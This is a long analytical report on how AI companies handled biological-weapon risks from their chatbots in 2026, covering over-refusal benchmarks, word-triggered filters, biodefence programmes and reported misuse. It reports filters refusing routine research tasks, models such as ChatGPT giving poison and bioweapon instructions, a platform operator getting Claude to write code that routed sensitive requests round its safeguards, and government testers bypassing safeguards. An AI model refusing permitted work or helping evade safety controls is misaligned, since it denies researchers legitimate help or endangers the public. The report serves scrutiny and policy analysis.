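The gap is a useful measure, but it depends on which requests a model ought to refuse. The dual-use requests in RefusalBench had a legitimate research purpose, and a vaccine researcher might reasonably want answers to them. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 17% of them, which makes it look careless by this measure, but it often left important parts out of its answers. It also refused a separate set of 15 plainly harmful requests 96% of the time. If those requests replace the dual-use ones in the calculation, Gemini's gap rises to about 92 points, the second highest of the 19 models. Google intends Gemini to help with research and defence,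 so it could fairly argue that the second comparison is closer to its policy.

#### Filters that react to words

Most refusals that Wintermute and colleagues recorded came from the companies' filters, before the model did any work. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%. Systems that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be perfect). The researchers think the filters were reacting mainly to the wording of a request rather than its biology.

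The test's design exaggerates this problem. The routine tasks contained many alarming words, while the researchers wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid such words and hid the danger in attached files. The researchers also accept that some developers might reasonably refuse a few of the routine tasks. The results therefore show that wording can cause filters to block routine tasks and allow hazardous ones, but not how often this happens in everyday use.

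Models might catch more hazardous tasks if they could examine them before a filter blocks them. When researchers asked GPT-5.5 and Grok to judge whether tasks were safe, the models correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous ones, compared with 13% when asked to carry them out. The improvement is small, and so is the sample, because the filters still blocked so many requests first. The models also missed most of the hidden hazards even when told to look for them.

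More recent results suggest that companies can reduce over-refusal without giving up much protection. On 29 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of BioTIER's 144 harmless prompts, far fewer than Sonnet 4.6 had in April. A week later it answered 56.7%, or about 28 more prompts, according to SecureBio, which traced the change to fewer blocks at the API level. Opus 5.5 still refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts, but it also refused more than 60 of the harmless ones.

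## What the companies did and disclosed from June to November 2026

In April the companies had defended the published chats and said that their safeguards were improving. Over the next seven months they signed a letter to Congress and announced biodefence programmes, and Anthropic described how working scientists had got around its controls. Most of this relates to the claim about safeguards, and much less to whether the chats that The New York Times described could have helped someone cause harm.

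### June: a letter about synthetic DNA

On 4 June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, named Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, which could leave the impression that Google had stayed out. It had not. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, is first on the list of signatories in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), and Pushmeet Kohli, one of its vice presidents, signed too. (FAI is the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank that organised the letter with the Institute for Progress.)

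Relman and Esvelt, two of the testers in the Times article, also signed. So did the executive director of SecureBio and the heads of two companies that would have to do the screening, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies.

Laboratories can order DNA online, and scientists have known for more than two decades how to rebuild some viruses from it. The signatories wanted sellers to check each order for dangerous sequences and confirm that the customer was legitimate before shipping. Makers of DNA synthesis machines would have similar duties. Sellers would also keep records so that investigators could trace a threat to its source, even if each piece of DNA had looked harmless on its own.

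Many of the largest sellers already did this screening voluntarily, but a buyer could still look for one that didn't. In February, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced a bill to make screening compulsory, with exemptions for clearly harmless products.

The letter fits well with the distinction Anthropic's Alexandra Sanderford drew in April between plausible text and what someone would need to act. Screening would work between the two, when a person who has instructions tries to get materials. It could make an answer like the Deep Research virus protocol much less useful, however good the text was. But screening was still voluntary when Sanderford spoke, so her distinction supports passing the law more than it defends the chats. Screening would also do nothing about the weather-balloon and airport chats, which dealt with spreading or transporting a weapon.

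The signatories were more cautious about AI than the companies' spokespeople had been. They called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and saw a real possibility that AI would erode the knowledge barrier that has kept people from obtaining biological weapons. They also wrote that AI systems now outperform PhD virologists on technical questions in the virologists' own fields. These statements don't contradict the joint reply about the Times chats, but they make it harder for the same companies to argue that a chatbot is just a quicker way to search the web.

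The letter's proposal would put new duties on DNA companies and none on AI companies. That is a poor reason to dismiss it, because Relman and Esvelt have no obvious interest in protecting AI companies, and the signatories argued that the case for screening did not depend on any view of AI.

### OpenAI's biodefence plan

OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), also from June, is mostly about using AI to defend against outbreaks and attacks. OpenAI promised to support faster work on vaccines and treatments, earlier detection of outbreaks, and better diagnosis and response. It also promised to measure how AI affects biological risk, including where its models could make misuse easier.

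The part most relevant to the April chats is trusted access, which gives approved institutions more capable tools than the public gets. In April, OpenAI had introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, and in May it had announced a programme to help trusted developers use it for biodefence. Under the June plan, OpenAI would monitor how institutions used such models and could narrow or withdraw their access. It ruled out using them to plan or troubleshoot dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties.

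This is half of what Esvelt wants, since he also wants more withheld from everyone else. OpenAI seemed to be moving the opposite way on that, because GPT-5.5 refused fewer of SecureBio's hazardous prompts in July than in May. The plan is therefore weak support for OpenAI's claim to be constantly improving its safeguards. It also has no deadlines or numerical targets that outsiders could use to check OpenAI's progress.

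OpenAI wrote in the plan that it knew from its own evaluations that advanced models "can meaningfully assist biology workflows". This is awkward for its defence of the chats in the Times, although the plan does not address them. In April OpenAI's spokesperson had denied that the weather-balloon chat meaningfully increased anyone's ability to cause harm.

Both statements could be true. Helping a team of scientists analyse data for months is very different from modelling how pollen would drift over a city, and OpenAI could reasonably argue that the balloon chat was too short or too general to matter. But the plan depends on models giving trained people something they would otherwise struggle to get, and those are the people Jens Kuhn thought the balloon chat could help. If OpenAI believes its models help well-meaning biologists but this chat wouldn't have helped a malicious one, it needs to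 explain why.

### July: Google's programme and its threshold

Google DeepMind announced a bioresilience programme on 16 July, together with Isomorphic Labs, Google's drug-discovery company. According to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, the programme aims to improve the monitoring of pathogens, speed up the design of vaccines and treatments, and strengthen the response to outbreaks. Google said it had built more than 15 partnerships over the previous year with governments, researchers and biosecurity organisations. It was also giving additional trusted partners access to its models. Under Google's safety framework, this kind of restricted release counts as low-risk.

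Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios that Google's models had not reached a critical capability level. She said that if one were reaching that level and Google didn't have appropriate safeguards, "then we would not be launching".

Her promise is firmer than Google's written policy, which lets the company consider what competitors have already released when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Her statement about the threshold mainly extends Google's earlier judgement of Gemini 3.1 Pro by five months. She cited the tests Google runs throughout development, so the judgement is Google's own.

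King's statement doesn't support what Google said about the chats. A model could give someone a dangerous protocol and still fall well short of Google's critical level for biology, and King's reported comments don't cover the lower "tracked" level that Google added in April.

Her comments therefore address neither Google's claim that Esvelt's chats were harmless nor its claim that newer models would refuse the more serious requests. The rise in Gemini's refusal rate by early July is much better evidence that Google's safeguards were improving.

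### The Wall Street Journal on ChatGPT's users

Until July nearly all the public evidence had come from testers. On 25 July, a date given by CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), The Wall Street Journal published an investigation that seemed to involve ordinary users. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, summarised its findings:

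- In the summer of 2025, hundreds of people around the world asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons.
- ChatGPT gave instructions patiently and at a level that suited a high school student.
- Experts on biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", according to people familiar with the matter.
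- OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities.

CybersecAsia wrote that hundreds of users had asked and that ChatGPT "had provided detailed, workable answers", which implies that all of them received one. The Decoder reported that only some users got step-by-step guides, and that the requests were spread over the whole period since the summer of 2025. Neither publication says how many people got a dangerous answer.

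Several hundred people is also a very small share of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in June 2026. It had fewer in 2025, but the people in the Journal's report would still have been roughly one in a million. That is reassuring about ChatGPT's users in general, but less so about safety, because a single capable and determined person could be enough to cause serious harm.

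OpenAI replied that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information. The bans support the last claim and fit OpenAI's April statement that it regularly monitors for jailbreaks. But a user who is banned after getting an answer still has the information. In these cases, the model's refusal training and the filter around it both seem to have failed.

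The Journal's findings do not affect the companies' joint reply about the Times transcripts, but they weaken the idea that chatbots give alarming answers only when an expert works hard to extract them.

The experts judged how accurate the answers were, which leaves the question of uplift open. Pearl thought that reliable books were probably still more dangerous than AI models. But the laboratory trial in which beginners struggled to make a virus is less comforting here, because some poisons are far easier to make. Those poisons would also usually threaten far fewer people, so the minority of requests about biological weapons probably mattered most for a mass attack.

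#### GPT-5's lowered rating

The Decoder, citing the Journal, also reported that OpenAI had internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the model's risk rating that autumn.

This is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI published. OpenAI said in the GPT-5 system card that it was treating gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, as High in biology, a precaution it had also taken with ChatGPT agent. It was still treating its newest large model as High in April 2026.

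The Journal may have been describing an internal rating separate from the public one, or OpenAI may have lowered its estimate of the risk but kept the safeguards in place. The Decoder doesn't report the new rating or what changed as a result. A company should be free to lower a rating when better tests justify it, just as Google cleared Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after further analysis. But if its staff were still finding dangerous answers, OpenAI should explain what the better evidence was.

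Executives also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't say "no" too often, because refusals could block health researchers. That worry was legitimate, and later tests of over-refusal supported it. But the emphasis had changed since June 2025, when OpenAI said it would err on the side of caution with the general public. If OpenAI loosened its safeguards that autumn, that would count against its claim of constant improvement, but the reported facts don't establish that it did.

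In August, OpenAI disputed a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July and divided the work among other teams. In TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said that the team still existed and that OpenAI had research leaders for several risks, including biological and chemical ones. Even by the Financial Times' account, the work continued, so the dispute is very weak evidence about whether ChatGPT's safeguards were getting better or worse.

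#### When OpenAI tells the police

OpenAI told the Journal that it sends such requests to law enforcement when it considers them credible, real-world dangers. It had explained how it decides this in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, the day before the Times article.

When OpenAI's monitoring flags a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it in context, along with any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. Most cases end with this review or a ban. If there are signs of serious harm, staff investigate further, and OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

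OpenAI wrote the policy mainly with shootings, bombings and other attacks in mind, and the word "imminent" suits those better than biological attacks. Someone who spent weeks or months working on a biological weapon, as Anthropic expected a beginner would have to, could be dangerous long before an attack was imminent. OpenAI does allow itself some discretion, because it says its criteria are flexible and that a user may never mention a target or a date.

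Hundreds of people asking about poisons will include students, novelists and the morbidly curious, and may include testers like Esvelt. Reporting all of them would expose many innocent people to a police investigation and make the few serious cases harder to find. OpenAI could show that its approach works, without exposing any user, by publishing how many of these users it investigated in depth and how many it considered credible threats.

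OpenAI broke no reporting law by not disclosing the cases. According to CybersecAsia, no US federal statute requires AI companies to report questions about making weapons. A bill introduced in June 2026, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days. The bill might require them to report a model that gives out weapons instructions, but it is less clear whether they would have to report the person who asked for them.

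OpenAI already had this process when it commented on the Gujarat arrest. If it could identify the physician's account, it could have checked his conversations rather than rely on public reports.

### September: Anthropic's five cases

On 10 September Anthropic published its report on the misuse of Claude. As far as Anthropic knew, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. The report is more useful than most company statements because it includes cases where the safeguards did not stop the work.

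Anthropic described five cases, including the researcher who had used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. It withheld the names of people, institutions and countries.

| User | Work | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| A platform serving dozens of life scientists | A grant application for gain-of-function research on a virus | Classifiers blocked every exchange about the application; Claude later helped edit related research documents |
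| A researcher using Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential | Classifiers kept the work off stronger models, but the weaker ones helped for weeks |
| A customer of an unauthorised reseller | A grant application on how certain viruses evade the immune system | Did not block it; Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| A researcher studying venoms | A catalogue of toxins and a system for designing new molecules, with medicines as the stated aim | Let most of it through, by design |
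| A researcher in a national programme | Redesigning toxins | Let most of it through, by design |

News coverage overstated the filters' success. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* and ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) both use "blocked" in their headlines, which describes the first case fairly well, at least at the start. In the other cases, Anthropic mostly stopped the users by banning their accounts after Claude had already helped them.

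Anthropic banned the accounts behind the first platform in May, but the platform's operator returned within days. The operator then described a coding job to Claude as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals, and had it write much of the code that sent sensitive requests to more permissive models.

#### What Anthropic could no longer promise

The most important disclosure was Anthropic's account of what its models could do. The company was confident that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help an expert with dangerous biological research. The evidence was no longer certain for its current models, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot make that same assurance" about them.

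The September statement is about experts, so it does not contradict Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to protect Opus 4. Anthropic made that decision because it could not rule out that the model would give a dangerous level of help to people with basic scientific training. A model can teach such people a great deal while giving experts almost nothing new.

The first half of Anthropic's statement supports Sanderford's defence of offering an older Claude when a newer one refused, but it says little about simpler questions like those the Times asked about the crop microbe.

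Anthropic did not withdraw its April reply about the Times chats, but the second half leaves it with a weaker basis for saying the same about an expert's conversation with one of its newest models. Anthropic didn't say exactly where the change came. Its only examples of the safer group were 2025 models, so it is unclear whether those it released in early 2026, such as Opus 4.6, belong to that group. Claude's toxin recipe could have come from a model in either group.

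Anthropic had responded to the uncertainty by restricting a wide range of dual-use research on recent models, most notably Claude Fable 5. It reported no biological misuse of its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos. The lack of detected cases supports its claim that it was improving its safeguards, but is weaker evidence than a test would be.

#### Toxins and the limits of a filter

The two toxin cases help explain one of the chats the Times reported. Anthropic said its classifier was meant to stop novices from getting information about known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The researchers were working on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons, so the classifier let most of the work through.

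Esvelt's recipe was also for a new toxin. He may have received it because Anthropic had not designed its filter to block that sort of request. This weakens Anthropic's April statement that it set aggressive refusal thresholds for biology. SecureBio's tests showed that the statement was accurate for many subjects, but Anthropic appears to have deliberately left novel toxins out of the filter's scope.

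Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot tell a user's intent in highly technical work, and so cannot allow all the benefit while preventing all the harm. It considered programmes for trusted users, not simply a wider filter, the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. OpenAI and Google had already started expanding such access in June and July, so all three companies had moved towards Esvelt's position, at least for their most capable biological tools.

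Vetting will be difficult, though. The people in Anthropic's five cases were working scientists, and some had the backing of credible institutions. Checking only that an applicant is a real virologist would have approved several of them. A company would also need to judge the institution and keep enough data to notice if an approved user's work changed. Anthropic also noted in its report that many scientists in the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so even an honest applicant might not know what the work is for.

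#### How alarming the cases were

Anthropic did not claim that any of the researchers intended harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company didn't know whether the research in the first case was "meant to be weaponised", though he found it concerning that a military institution planned to do the work.

Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before publication, went much further and called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. The published evidence does not establish this, though he may have good reasons for thinking so. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who also reviewed the report, said it gave real-world support to the concern that bad actors were covertly using advanced AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

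Anthropic had also searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states. It found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic presented all this as evidence that such scientists wanted to use Claude and were willing to evade its controls, not as evidence that an AI-assisted attack was close. That reading seems right. The cases show demand from the skilled people whom the companies' April replies had hardly discussed, and in at least one, a current model did substantial work.

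### November: a government test

Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, reported that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office had bypassed the safeguards on four major AI platforms to produce attack plans. Neither scenario involved a biological attack, so the test neither supports nor contradicts the companies' April statements about the chats in the New York Times report.
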